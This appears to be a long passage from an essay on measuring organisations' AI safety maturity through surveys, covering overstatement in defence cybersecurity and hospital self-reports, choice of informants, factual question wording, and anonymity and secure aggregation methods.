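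An earlier official audit is too small to show how large the overstatement is. In 2019, the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors without using a statistical sample. It dropped 17 of them, mostly for reasons such as having an expired contract or no sensitive information, and assessed the remaining nine and one contractor from outside the selection.

The types of failure are more informative for a survey designer than the pass rates. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten requirements that the centre's assessors most often found unmet. Encryption validated against a federal standard tops the list. A company that encrypts all its files with an unvalidated product could sincerely believe that it complies. The list also includes recurring work, such as assessing risks, scanning for vulnerabilities,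 reviewing logs and testing incident response. An informant can easily assume that this work is done because a policy requires it, and the same applies to red teaming or monitoring an AI system after release.

### Rising scores and falling confidence

In the 2026 CyberSheath survey of 302 contractors, the average score rose to +51, from +33 in 2025 and −12 in 2024 (MeriTalk, 2026). Over the same two years, the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%. Only 67% of respondents had filed a score, so the average leaves out a third of the sample, and those companies may well be less prepared.

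Falling confidence could mean that contractors have knowingly begun to inflate their scores, or that they understand the requirements better and have become more cautious. Outside assessments were due to begin that November, which would give any company a reason to recheck its paperwork. The government paused those assessments in July, but the pause can't have caused the contractors' doubts because the interviews took place in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) nevertheless presents the doubts as following the decision to pause.

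Confidence is an unreliable measure. Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026) reports that 96% of 273 defence contractors surveyed in the days after the pause were confident that a review would uphold their score. Much of the gap between 96% and 65% may come from the wording, since Kiteworks seems to have counted people who were only somewhat confident. Kiteworks, which sells a secure platform for exchanging data, also repeats BCG's mistake by describing yes-or-no answers from the same respondents as the "verifiable facts" behind its own readiness index.

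The Kiteworks survey included four factual questions about the pause, so those answers can be checked. Respondents who were very confident averaged 2.48 correct answers, the same as those who were somewhat confident. A maturity survey that asks respondents how confident they are and gives more weight to confident answers might therefore not gain any accuracy by doing so.

In the CyberSheath survey, 63% of the contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had paid an adviser or service provider to help them prepare. More than a third therefore seem to have failed at least once despite professional help. These results are also self-reported, and companies that failed may have been less willing to say so.

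The second phase of the department's certification programme would have required third-party assessments for many contractors from 10 November 2026. In 2021, officials expected about 40,000 companies to need one. Comparing the results with the scores on file could have produced the first large estimate of overstatement in a maturity survey of this kind.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program and began a 60-day review. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that self-assessments remain in force. Cost was a main objection. MeriTalk cites official estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses from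 industry, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Government-led assessments continue. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October.

The contractors' experience applies only partly to AI. Defence contractors have a stronger reason to overstate than most respondents to AI surveys, because they need a score to win work, but they also have a stronger reason to be careful, because they risk prosecution for a false one. The 110 requirements are fixed and assessors have detailed guidance on each, while "a fully operational monitoring system" for AI leaves much more to the informant's judgement. With vaguer questions, weaker incentives and no penalties, AI surveys could produce either more overstatement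 than in defence or less. These cases therefore don't justify subtracting a set number of points from an AI maturity score.

### Hospitals' safety practices

Hospitals' answers can be checked against a different kind of benchmark, official records of what happened to their patients. The Leapfrog Group, an organisation of large employers and public agencies that buy health care in the United States, asks hospitals which safety measures they have adopted and publishes the results. Part of its questionnaire covers a set of "safe practices", and Leapfrog ranked hospitals in quarters on this part so that patients could see which were in the top 25%.

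Leslie Kernisan and colleagues (2009) compared urban hospitals' scores on the 2006 questionnaire with patients' risk of dying in hospital. According to Medical Xpress (2009), they adjusted for how ill patients were, how many patients each hospital treated and whether it was a teaching hospital. They also tried three shorter versions of the score. The adjusted death rate was close to 2% in every quarter of hospitals ranked by score, so patients were no more likely to survive at the highest-scoring hospitals than at the lowest-scoring ones. HMP Global Learning Network describes a later study of trauma centres that found no association between the same self-reports and either deaths or infections caught in hospital.

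*Dissecting Leapfrog* (Shawna Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared hospitals' safe-practice scores with records that hospitals must submit to the government and with the financial penalties that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, imposes for poor results. The scores were heavily skewed towards the top of the scale and had little association with the compulsory measures or the penalties.

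Hospitals may have overstated their practices, but the studies can't establish that. The practices may have been real and had little effect on deaths. Differences between patients that the adjustment missed may have hidden an effect. Random error in the answers would also weaken any association, by a known amount:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation in scores that is real)*

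If the true correlation between safe practices and deaths is −0.3, and a quarter of the variation in reported scores reflects real differences between hospitals, the observed correlation is −0.3 × √0.25, or −0.15. A study of modest size could easily miss a correlation that small. It is even harder to detect when many hospitals score near the top of the scale, because their scores differ less.

Correlation also does not reveal overstatement that is the same everywhere, because adding 10 points to every hospital's score leaves the ranking unchanged. A strong association would therefore have shown that the scores put hospitals in roughly the right order, but the average could still have been far too high. The Leapfrog studies test whether a self-reported score helps an outsider choose between organisations, and for safe practices it apparently didn't.

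Earlier research by Ashish Jha and colleagues (2008) found that the other three parts of the same questionnaire did correlate with deaths. One of Kernisan's co-authors cited it in a comment on HealthBlawg (2009), objecting to readers who took the study as a verdict on Leapfrog as a whole. Those three parts asked whether doctors ordered drugs by computer, whether specialists staffed the intensive care unit, and whether the hospital met standards for certain high-risk procedures. A hospital manager can answer such questions by looking around the building, and a visitor could catch a false answer in an afternoon. That may be why the answers correlated better with deaths, although these measures may simply save more lives.

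The hospital evidence is a reason to distrust rankings in AI surveys more than averages. An investor who prefers a company at level four to one at level three is relying on the kind of difference that was uninformative for hospital patients. Testing this would be harder for AI than for hospitals, because AI has no equivalent of the death register. Counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute because a company that monitors its systems closely will find and record more failures than one that doesn't, so the more mature company may appear more dangerous.

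## Choosing respondents and wording questions

The hospital questions that did track death rates asked about things a manager could check by walking round the building. An AI survey can do the same by asking people who see the practice at work for facts they can count or look up. This won't stop deliberate lying, but it will reduce overstatement that comes from not knowing the answer or from wording that encourages a generous one.

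### One informant or several

Most surveys of organisations question one person in each, usually a senior one. This costs less than questioning several people, and a senior manager may be the only person with a view of the whole organisation. Kumar, Stern and Anderson (1993), in *Conducting interorganizational research using key informants*, observed that researchers kept relying on single informants even though methodologists recommended several. They suggested this might be because it is hard to choose suitable informants and to get them to agree with one another.

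They addressed the first problem by checking each informant's competence. An AI survey could ask, "When did you last take part in reviewing an AI system before its release?" Someone who has never done so may still be a good source on budgets and board meetings, but not on testing.

EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) suggests how much the choice of informant can matter. It covers 975 executives in seven roles, at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion in 21 countries. Only 18% of chief executives claimed strong controls on AI fairness and bias, against an average of 33% across the C-suite. For AI systems' compliance with regulations, the figures were 14% and 29%. A survey of chief executives alone would therefore have reported strong controls in these areas about half as often as EY found across the C-suite.

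Senior leaders were more positive than more junior managers when the consultancy Sopra Steria asked 200 UK business professionals to rate their organisation's AI maturity from 1 to 5 in six areas. According to CFOtech UK's *Leaders overestimate UK organisations' AI readiness gap* (2026), 67% of senior leaders rated governance highly, compared with 46% of mid-level and junior managers. If half of the respondents were senior leaders, the margin of error on that 21-point gap is about 13 points either way, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

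The survey has no outside benchmark, so it can't show whether the leaders or the managers are right, though its headline implies that the leaders are wrong. Managers work closer to the systems, but they may be unaware of controls that head office runs. EY's result is just as ambiguous. The chief executives it surveyed were more worried about AI than their colleagues, which could make them more candid or simply more pessimistic. A chief risk officer who claims strong controls may know them better, or may be defending her own work.

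Neither firm reports matching respondents within organisations, so some of each gap may reflect real differences between the two groups' employers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, describes a larger gap between surveys with different respondents. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while a survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that did. Allen thinks executives may feel pressure to report AI use, but attributes much of the gap to what each figure counts. The executive survey gives more weight to large firms, which employ most people and use AI most.

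Comparing colleagues in the same organisation avoids this problem. Van de Vijver and Ivens, in *An empirical analysis of multiple respondents’ perceptual gaps in dyadic research*, questioned 82 people at six companies about how well each company worked with a particular supplier or customer. They compared strategic staff with tactical staff on 11 items at each company, and strategic staff gave the higher average in 50 of the 66 comparisons. At one company, though, strategic staff gave the lower average on six of the 11 items. The researchers suggest that tactical staff see more of the daily problems, and that strategic staff are often responsible for the relationship and so reluctant to criticise it. Both explanations could apply to AI governance, although whether somebody tested a chatbot is less a matter of opinion than trust between companies.

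### Learning from disagreement

Suppose a chief technology officer says her company tested its customer chatbot before release, and an engineer there says it didn't. If both are answering the same question about the same chatbot, one of them is wrong. The officer may be describing what the policy requires. The engineer may have joined after the test, or may not know that the supplier ran one. Researchers can't tell from the answers alone which one to believe, and always accepting the less flattering answer would replace a bias towards overstating maturity with a bias towards understating it.

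Disagreement between informants puts a lower limit on the error rate. For a yes-or-no fact, each pair that disagrees contains exactly one wrong answer, so if 30% of pairs disagree, at least 15% of all answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because informants who agree may share the same false belief.

With numerical scores, the difference between two colleagues reveals random error but hides any bias they share:

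*difference = (true score + shared bias + error A) − (true score + shared bias + error B) = error A − error B*

If two informants' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of σ√2. So if differences between colleagues' scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, each informant's random error has a standard deviation of about 20. Averaging two informants' scores reduces this to about 14, but doesn't reduce any bias they share. Colleagues who are loyal to the same employer or have read the same policy are likely to share some.

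A weighted average is a better way to combine conflicting answers than a simple one. *Informants in organizational marketing research* (van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, 2002) found that weighting informants by their confidence or competence gave more accurate results. Competence is the safer choice for an AI survey, because the more confident defence contractors in the Kiteworks survey did not know more. Suppose an executive gives a score of 80, a governance lead 50 and an engineer 40. The simple average is 57. If the governance lead and the engineer each get double weight because they correctly answered factual questions about the systems, the average is 52.

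Several informants can also be better than one very senior one. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* used two case studies to compare single top managers with groups of informants, some of whom had no management duties. The groups more accurately judged their organisation's ability to adapt. However, accuracy seems to have been measured against the views of knowledgeable top managers and the whole workforce. The result therefore shows that the groups came closer to the collective view, which could itself be too favourable.

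A reasonable design for an AI safety survey would question the person who runs governance, an engineer or product manager from a randomly chosen team, and someone in risk or internal audit who did not build the controls. They should answer separately, because a junior employee is unlikely to contradict an executive in a joint response. Where they disagree, the researcher can ask each of them which system and test they had in mind, since some contradictions will turn out to be differences in definition. The researcher should keep the original answers even if the respondents later agree, because the engineer may have deferred to a senior colleague without being persuaded by evidence.

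The budget may not allow three informants for every question. *What drives key informant accuracy?* (2012), an analysis of 127 studies from marketing and management journals, gives guidance on when a second source is particularly necessary. An AI survey could limit the second and third informants to questions on testing, monitoring and incidents, where an executive is most likely to lack knowledge.

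### Rewriting a question about testing

The question "How mature is your safety testing?", answered on a scale from 1 to 5, leaves the informant to decide what counts as AI, what counts as a safety test, how many systems must undergo one, whether a test from three years ago still counts, and what separates a 3 from a 4. The informant can choose a generous interpretation each time.

Changing the question to "Do you test your AI systems for safety?" removes the arbitrary scale but leaves most of the problem, because a firm that tests 12 of its 40 systems can truthfully answer "yes", as can a firm that tests all 40. If every firm in a sample tested 12 of its 40 systems, the survey would show that 100% of organisations test their AI, even though 70% of the systems went untested.

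A better version asks for four facts:

1. **The number of systems in use.** "How many AI systems was your organisation using on 30 June 2026?" The questionnaire has to define a system, including whether one purchased model built into six products counts once or six times.
2. **The number tested.** "How many of those systems did someone test for harmful or unsafe behaviour between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026?" A definition should say whether a supplier's test counts.
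3. **The date of the last test.** "When did the most recent of these tests finish?" This exposes a programme that has lapsed, and an informant who can't find a date may realise that she was describing a plan.
4. **The person who signed it.** "What is the job title of the person who signed off the results?" A test that nobody signed may have been an informal trial by the developers.

The firm's coverage is now 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. This figure is easier to interpret than a 3 on a maturity scale, and it gives a later auditor something specific to check.

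A single coverage figure can hide differences between types of system. The firm may have tested 8 of its 10 customer-facing systems (80%), where failures would harm the public, and 4 of its 30 internal tools (13%). That could be a sensible use of limited staff, so the survey should ask about the two groups separately. Coverage will also be overstated if the firm leaves untested systems out of its count. Allen notes that early workplace surveys found employees using generative AI without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT staff. Asking how the firm counted its 40 systems, and when the count was last updated, would show how reliable it is.

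Counting every system may take too long in a large company. The designer can instead ask the informant to pick one system from the company's list by a fixed random rule, then answer detailed questions about it. With 300 companies, the share of chosen systems that someone had tested estimates the companies' average coverage, with a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points. Because each company's result is either 0% or 100%, this method is a poor measure of any single company and suits a national survey better than a ranking.

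A small change in the scope of even a simple question can make a large difference to the answers. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked American firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and measured use rose at once from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The increase came from uses the earlier question had missed, such as marketing and administration. The main European survey asks about eight specific technologies, which may remind respondents of uses that a general question would miss. A maturity survey could likewise list types of AI system before asking for a total, since forgotten systems are probably less likely to have been tested.

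Factual questions are harder to answer than rating scales, and some informants will guess. Many answers of exactly 10, 20 or 50 systems are a warning sign of guessing. Letting informants save the questionnaire and consult a colleague should help, provided they record who supplied each answer.

### "Don't know" options and recall periods

Respondents who can't answer "don't know" must guess or leave the survey. Allen reports that in the last four Census surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI. Questions about who tested which system, and when, are harder to answer, so readers should be suspicious of a maturity survey in which nobody reports being unsure.

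How researchers count "don't know" answers affects the result. Suppose that out of 300 companies, 180 say they tested a system, 75 say they did not and 45 don't know. Excluding the last group gives a prevalence of 71%, while counting it as untested gives 60%. If the other answers are correct, the true figure among these companies is between 60% and 75%, and researchers should publish that range. "Don't know" should also be a separate option from "prefer not to say", since a respondent whose lawyer has forbidden an answer may still know it. To reduce the number of unknowns, researchers can ask respondents to name a colleague who would know.

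A question's recall period, the stretch of time it covers, should match how often the activity happens. The Census Bureau's original AI question covered two weeks, which suits software that people use daily but is too short for safety tests. A company that runs a one-day test every 13 weeks has only about a 15% chance of having run one in any two-week period, so most companies on that schedule would appear to do no testing.

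Asking "Have you ever tested this system?" causes the opposite problem, because a test run three major updates ago counts as much as one run last month. A year is a reasonable compromise for tests, and a month may be better for reviewing logs. Stating exact dates is safer than "in the past year", because people often remember events as more recent than they were, and a company that tested 14 months ago would like to count that test. For systems that change often, the question should cover tests since the last major update.

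### Whether a control works

A control can exist and cover every system but still fail to prevent harm. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the American Arbitration Association's AAA-ICDR Institute, shows how much the answers change when the question is about effectiveness. In its survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders, 87% of organisations had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% said that these worked effectively in practice. Another 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution.

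The lower figure is probably more informative, because respondents had little to gain by admitting that their framework did not work well. But "effectively" is as vague as "mature". One respondent may take it to mean that the framework prevents all serious incidents, and another that staff fill in the forms. The institute's questions about stages are more precise. Organisations applied governance most often during development and testing (72%), less often in monitoring after release (44%) and hardly ever when retiring a system (4%). If the question hadn't specified a stage, a company that applies governance only during development could have said that it governs its AI.

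Some surveys ask instead how confident respondents are that they would pass an audit. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, asked this of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders in early 2026. Recamara reports in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* that 78% lacked full confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. That figure combines people who expected to fail with people who were fairly sure of passing. In the AAA-ICDR survey, 22% were very confident that they could produce sufficient evidence of their governance decisions and 72% were somewhat confident. From these answers, an analyst could report that 78% lacked full confidence or that 94% had at least some.

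The 90-day limit adds another ambiguity, since a company with no records today might be confident of creating them in time. Confidence also depends on temperament, not just governance. In the AAA-ICDR survey, confidence in audit readiness rose to 61% among organisations with extensive AI deployment, possibly because they keep better records or because their leaders are more enthusiastic about AI.

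Grant Thornton also asked whether organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures, and only one in five had. That question is better because it asks about a specific event that either happened or did not. After the count of tested systems, researchers could similarly ask how many of the 12 failed a test, and how many of those the company changed or withdrew before release. If none failed, the systems may be safe or the tests may be too easy, so researchers should also ask what result would have counted as a failure. Informants may refuse to answer for legal reasons, but researchers can learn more from a refusal than from a confident self-rating of 4 out of 5.

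### Forgiving introductions

Forgiving wording can be a short, easily added introduction to a question, such as "Companies vary in how many of their AI systems they have tested."

The evidence on forgiving wording is mixed, as Bursztyn and colleagues show. In one study of voting, answer options that let non-voters save face modestly improved accuracy. In another study, supportive wording led people to report more sexual behaviour that others might disapprove of. A study of sexual media found no overall effect, though people who scored high on a test of socially desirable responding did admit to more. An online survey on four sensitive topics, including drink-driving, found no consistent difference between forgiving and plain questions.

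More admissions do not necessarily mean more accurate answers. An introduction that presents poor testing as normal may suggest that the researcher expects to hear about it, and some respondents will then understate what they do. It can also make the question seem sensitive to people who hadn't thought of it that way. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 25 words and avoiding moral adjectives such as "responsible". Surveys of "responsible AI" maturity have that word in their titles. A designer could instead call the questionnaire a survey of AI testing and monitoring practices, which is also more accurate.

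A survey designer can test an introduction the same way as a promise of anonymity, by giving it to a random half of the sample. Finding out which half answered more accurately would still require records from at least some of the companies.

### Questions about peers

Researchers can also ask respondents what other people or companies do. This lets respondents describe a common failing without admitting to it, and researchers hope the answers will reflect what respondents know from their own experience.

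The best-known recent example concerns AI use by students, who were under pressure to understate it. For *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90%. According to the University of Chicago, the two figures should estimate the same thing because respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

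If the true share of users is *T*, students conceal *c* points of it when describing themselves, and they overestimate their peers by *m* points, then:

*gap = (T + m) − (T − c) = m + c*

The 30-point gap would be all concealment if the true share were 90%, all misjudgement if it were 60%, and half of each if it were 75%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said he thought the true share was close to 90%, but acknowledged that the researchers had no record of actual use.

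The researchers asked other undergraduates (98 of them, according to The Hechinger Report) to explain the gap. Many described AI use as a sign of laziness or inability to do the work, which supports concealment as an explanation. One thought that a small number of users had led others to assume that most students used AI. That is also plausible, because a student sees ChatGPT open on a classmate's laptop but doesn't notice the classmates who never open it. These explanations are opinions about other people, so they can't determine how much each cause contributed.

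Separate evidence suggests that students conceal some uses of AI. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto found almost three times as much AI-assisted cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates when they asked indirectly as when they asked directly. But cheating is more shameful than merely using AI, so the finding doesn't show how much of the Chicago gap is due to concealment.

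The wording of the peer question may also have widened the gap. The Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students use it, then a typical student does, and every respondent could correctly say so, giving a result of 100% for peers without any concealment or misjudgement. Asking "Out of 100 students at this university, how many use AI?" would have avoided the ambiguity. The wording can't easily explain the answers about frequency, though. Imas said the median answer for peers was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one.

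With safety testing, the pressure is to overreport, so one would expect informants to rate their own company above its peers. A question might read, "Of the ten companies most similar to yours, how many test every AI system before release?" Bursztyn and colleagues advise defining the peer group carefully, and find that such questions work best when respondents know the group well and its members are alike. Governance leads have less contact with their peers than students who share lecture halls, and rarely see a competitor's test records. They may instead judge competitors by their press releases, which would make the peer estimate too high, or by their publicised failures, which would make it too low.

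Even an accurate peer estimate would describe the industry rather than the informant's company, so it can't correct a single company's maturity score. Asking about other teams in the same company is more promising. An engineer may be reluctant to say that her own team skipped a test but willing to say that two of the four teams she works with did. She has probably seen what those teams do, and the researcher can compare her answer with theirs.

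## Anonymity and confidentiality

An engineer who reports that two of her company's four teams skipped a safety test will want to know who can read her answer. Researchers can offer her anonymity, which means they don't know who she is, or only confidentiality, which means they know but promise not to tell. The difference matters most when someone presses them to identify her. Researchers without a list of names have nothing to give a court, but those with one can keep their promise only as long as the law, their security and their staff allow.

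### Who might see the answer

An answer can be anonymous to one reader and only confidential to another. That may be why Reuel and colleagues could promise both anonymity and confidentiality in the Stanford and Accenture survey. The outside firm that recruited and rewarded the respondents presumably had to know who they were, even if it passed on only their answers. Survey designers therefore have to consider each possible reader separately.

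| Possible reader | What the informant may fear | What protects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Embarrassment, or a later leak | Collecting no names, email addresses or internet addresses |
| Sponsor | A sales call, or a weaker position as a client or supplier | An independent team that gives the sponsor only group results |
| Employer | Dismissal or a damaged career | Private submission, with no copy to the company |
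| Regulator or court | An investigation, or use of the answer as evidence | Never linking names to answers, or deleting the link early |
| Public | Bad press and lost customers | Publishing results only for large groups |

Answers are often hardest to keep from the employer, because the informant may be using a company laptop and a link sent to a company email address. Protecting the informant is also different from protecting the company. An index that publishes scores by company but withholds informants' names won't reassure someone who fears a lawsuit against the company. It may reassure someone who fears dismissal, though not by much if only three people could have answered.

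### What anonymity leaves unchanged

Anonymity weakens the motives to avoid material losses and to impress others, but it doesn't correct answers inflated by self-image or honest ignorance. It also doesn't weaken any motive that depends on the published average. Suppose a government will regulate an industry if its average maturity score is low. Every manager in the industry then benefits from a high average, regardless of who gave which answer. In a survey of 1,000 companies, a manager who exaggerates by 50 points raises the average by only 0.05 points, so the temptation should be small. In a survey of 25 companies, the same exaggeration raises it by 2 points, and a trade association could encourage all its members to exaggerate.

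Respondents also have reason to doubt a promise of anonymity. Bursztyn and colleagues describe it as potentially "cheap talk", since a researcher gives up nothing by making it. They cite research showing that workers' ID numbers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, seemed anonymous but could reveal who the workers were.

### How answers identify a company

Deleting a company's name doesn't make its answers anonymous. According to research that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, postcode, gender and date of birth together can single out 87% of people in the United States. Companies are easier to single out because there are fewer of them and they publish more about themselves.

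The Stanford and Accenture survey covered 1,000 companies in 20 countries and 19 industries. Combining country and industry gives 380 cells, with an average of 2.6 companies in each. If *n* companies fall into *k* cells at random, with every cell equally likely, then:

*share of companies alone in their cell ≈ e^(−n/k)*

With 380 cells, about 7% of companies, or 72, would be alone in their cell. But the questionnaire also asked about revenue and the informant's job. Four equally common revenue bands would raise the number of cells to 1,520 and the share of companies alone in their cell to 52%. Adding five equally common job titles would raise the share to 88%. Real companies are spread unevenly across cells, so a large American bank will share its cell with more companies than this calculation assumes, and an airline in a small country with fewer.

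A reader can identify a company that is alone in its cell if no other company fits the description, for example if the country has only one airline with revenue above 10 billion dollars. If the country has three, the reader may not know which one took part, but another answer may reveal it, such as whether the company resells AI models. Competitors and former employees can guess better than the public. Informants could also type the name of a product in the questionnaire's free-text boxes, which were for measures not on its list.

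Coarser categories are the simplest remedy. Five regions and six sectors give 30 cells with an average of 33 companies each. Adding four revenue bands lowers the average to eight, but the formula still predicts that fewer than one company in the whole sample would be alone in its cell. However, nobody can then compare individual countries or narrow industries. If the analysis needs only the region, it is better to ask only for the region, because merging countries after collection hides them from the public but not from the researchers.

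A minimum cell size, such as ten companies, stops a report from publishing results for very small groups. It also has to apply to the companies that are in one published group but not in another that overlaps it. Suppose a report gives an average score of 61 for 12 companies and 60 for the 11 of them that are not state-owned. Readers can then calculate that the one state-owned company scored 12 × 61 − 11 × 60, or 72.

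Researchers can also withhold the microdata, the file with one row of answers per company, and publish only tables. This makes it harder for others to check the analysis. A compromise is to let approved researchers use the file on a secure computer and to inspect their results before releasing them.

### Experiments on privacy and candour

Greater privacy often makes people somewhat more candid. In the Norwegian voting experiment, removing the interviewer cut overreporting by a third, from 4.2% by telephone to 2.8% online. Respondents were still identifiable to the researchers, who needed records of who had voted to measure overreporting. Many AI maturity surveys are already online, so their published scores include any gain in candour from removing the interviewer.

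Moving a survey from paper to computer matters less. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* (Dodou and de Winter, 2014) combined 51 studies with about 16,700 participants and found practically no difference between paper and computer in scores on scales of socially desirable responding. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2015) combined 460 comparisons covering 125,672 respondents and found that people admitted to more undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper. The effect was strongest for the most sensitive behaviours. These findings are compatible because a general tendency to present oneself well is different from a willingness to admit a particular act.

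Promises of confidentiality also have small effects. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Singer, von Thurn and Miller (1995) reviewed earlier experiments and found that assurances improved responses slightly when the questions were sensitive and made little difference otherwise. In an AI survey, asking how many systems went on sale despite failing a safety test is certainly sensitive, so a promise should help more there than with a question about how many systems are in use, which is probably not very sensitive.

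These experiments mostly concern individuals, and privacy may matter more to companies because their lawyers can stop them from taking part. In *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, Weitzner (2024) quotes a finding, from work on critical infrastructure, that private companies will not participate candidly unless they are assured of confidentiality.

Greater privacy can also make answers less accurate. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also led to more satisficing, or giving answers just good enough to get through the questionnaire. The researchers attribute this to people having less reason to think carefully when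 they can't be held accountable.

This is a particular problem for the factual questions that an AI survey ought to ask, since looking up how many systems a company tested takes effort. Suppose anonymity reduces the average overstatement from 10 points to 7 but raises the standard deviation of random error from 20 points to 25. The typical error, combining both, is then:

*typical error = √(bias² + random error²)*

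In this calculation, anonymity raises the total error in one company's score from 22.4 points to 26.0, but lowers it for the average of 400 companies from about 10.0 to 7.1, because most of the random error cancels out. Anonymity could therefore improve a national average while making it harder to find out which kinds of company do better. The calculation is optimistic if careless respondents tend to agree with flattering statements, because their errors would then add to the bias.

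### When assurances raise suspicion

Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992), in *Confidentiality assurances in surveys*, found that people who received a more elaborate assurance of confidentiality expected more threatening questions and were less willing to take part. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that heavy emphasis on anonymity can also lead people to skip questions or answer defensively.

A company may reasonably become suspicious if a questionnaire about staff training comes with two pages of confidentiality guarantees. The informant may then send it to the legal department, which is likely to make the answers less candid. A few plain sentences at the start are probably enough. In a pilot, researchers can test whether respondents understood and believed the guarantee by asking who they think will see their answers.

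### What anonymity costs

If answers are anonymous, researchers can't ask an informant why she reported testing 50 systems when her company uses only 40. They don't know which companies still need a reminder. They can't match the answers of the three informants from one company, or tell whether one person has filled in the questionnaire five times. They also usually need to know who answered to check the answers against evidence.

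Anonymity also makes it harder to measure change. Suppose companies' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points. If a survey draws a fresh sample of 300 companies each year, the estimated change between two years has a standard error of 25 × √(2/300), or 2.0 points. If the same 300 companies answer in both years and their scores have a correlation of 0.7 between years, the standard error is 25 × √(2 × 0.3/300), or 1.1 points. Matching that precision with fresh samples would take 1,000 companies a year. Linking each company's answers across years also shows whether the average moved because companies changed or because different companies answered.

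Several designs recover part of what anonymity gives up.

**A trusted third party** holds a list that matches each company's name to a code. The researchers receive only the codes and answers, and the third party doesn't see the answers. It can send reminders and pass on questions about a code without telling the researchers which company the code belongs to. This is confidentiality, not anonymity, because the two could combine their records, voluntarily or under a court order. If the third party also sees the answers, a breach of its systems alone could reveal what each company said. MIT researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* say that companies often refused to share data on their cyberattack losses this way, because the third party might be hacked or disclose the data by accident.

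**One-time tokens** are random codes that each open the questionnaire once. They prevent repeat answers and preserve anonymity if nobody records which company received which token. Researchers can ask respondents to report completion on a separate page, so that companies that have finished don't get reminders. Neither the questionnaire nor the completion page should store exact times, because a company that reports completion at 15:04 probably submitted the answers that arrived at 15:03.

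**Respondent-made codes** link answers from different years without a list of names. Each informant builds a code from facts that don't change, and builds it again the following year. If a code has four parts and informants reproduce each part correctly 95% of the time, only 81% of the codes will match. A company's informant may also be a different person the next year. Company facts such as the founder's birthplace would stay the same, but outsiders can easily look them up. A random phrase that the company keeps in its governance files would work better.

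### Adding up figures that nobody can read

Companies can also calculate a joint average without showing their figures to anyone. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* proposed in 2011 that rival financial institutions measure their combined risk using secret sharing, in which each institution splits its figure into random parts.

Suppose companies A, B and C have maturity scores of 40, 70 and 55. Each splits its score into three numbers, chosen at random except that the last three digits of their sum give the score. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other two companies.

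| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score (40) | 310 | 512 | 218 |
| B's score (70) | 125 | 630 | 315 |
| C's score (55) | 904 | 77 | 74 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 339 | 219 | 607 |

The companies reveal only the bottom row. Its sum is 1,165, and the last three digits, 165, are the total of the three scores. The average is therefore 55. B has seen only a random number from A, which reveals nothing about A's score. But if B and C work together, they can subtract their own scores from 165 to find A's, and no method that reveals an exact total can prevent this.

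### How SCRAM works

*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues at MIT, 2020) describes Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement, a platform that uses encryption to pool companies' cybersecurity data.

1. The researchers and companies agree on the questions and on a spreadsheet with a fixed layout, so that every company's answer to a given question is in the same cell.
2. Each company collects its own data and enters it. The early prototype required staff to do this by hand on computers without a network connection, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022).
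3. The companies' software creates a shared key for locking data, and a secret key for each company. Unlocking anything requires all the secret keys.
4. Each company locks its spreadsheet and sends it to a central server.
5. The server adds up the matching cells while they are still locked. This is possible because SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. Adding the encrypted forms of 40 and 70 produces an encrypted form of 110.
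6. Every company uses its secret key to help unlock the totals, and nothing else.
7. The researchers divide the totals by the number of companies to get averages. Each company can then compare itself with the group in private.

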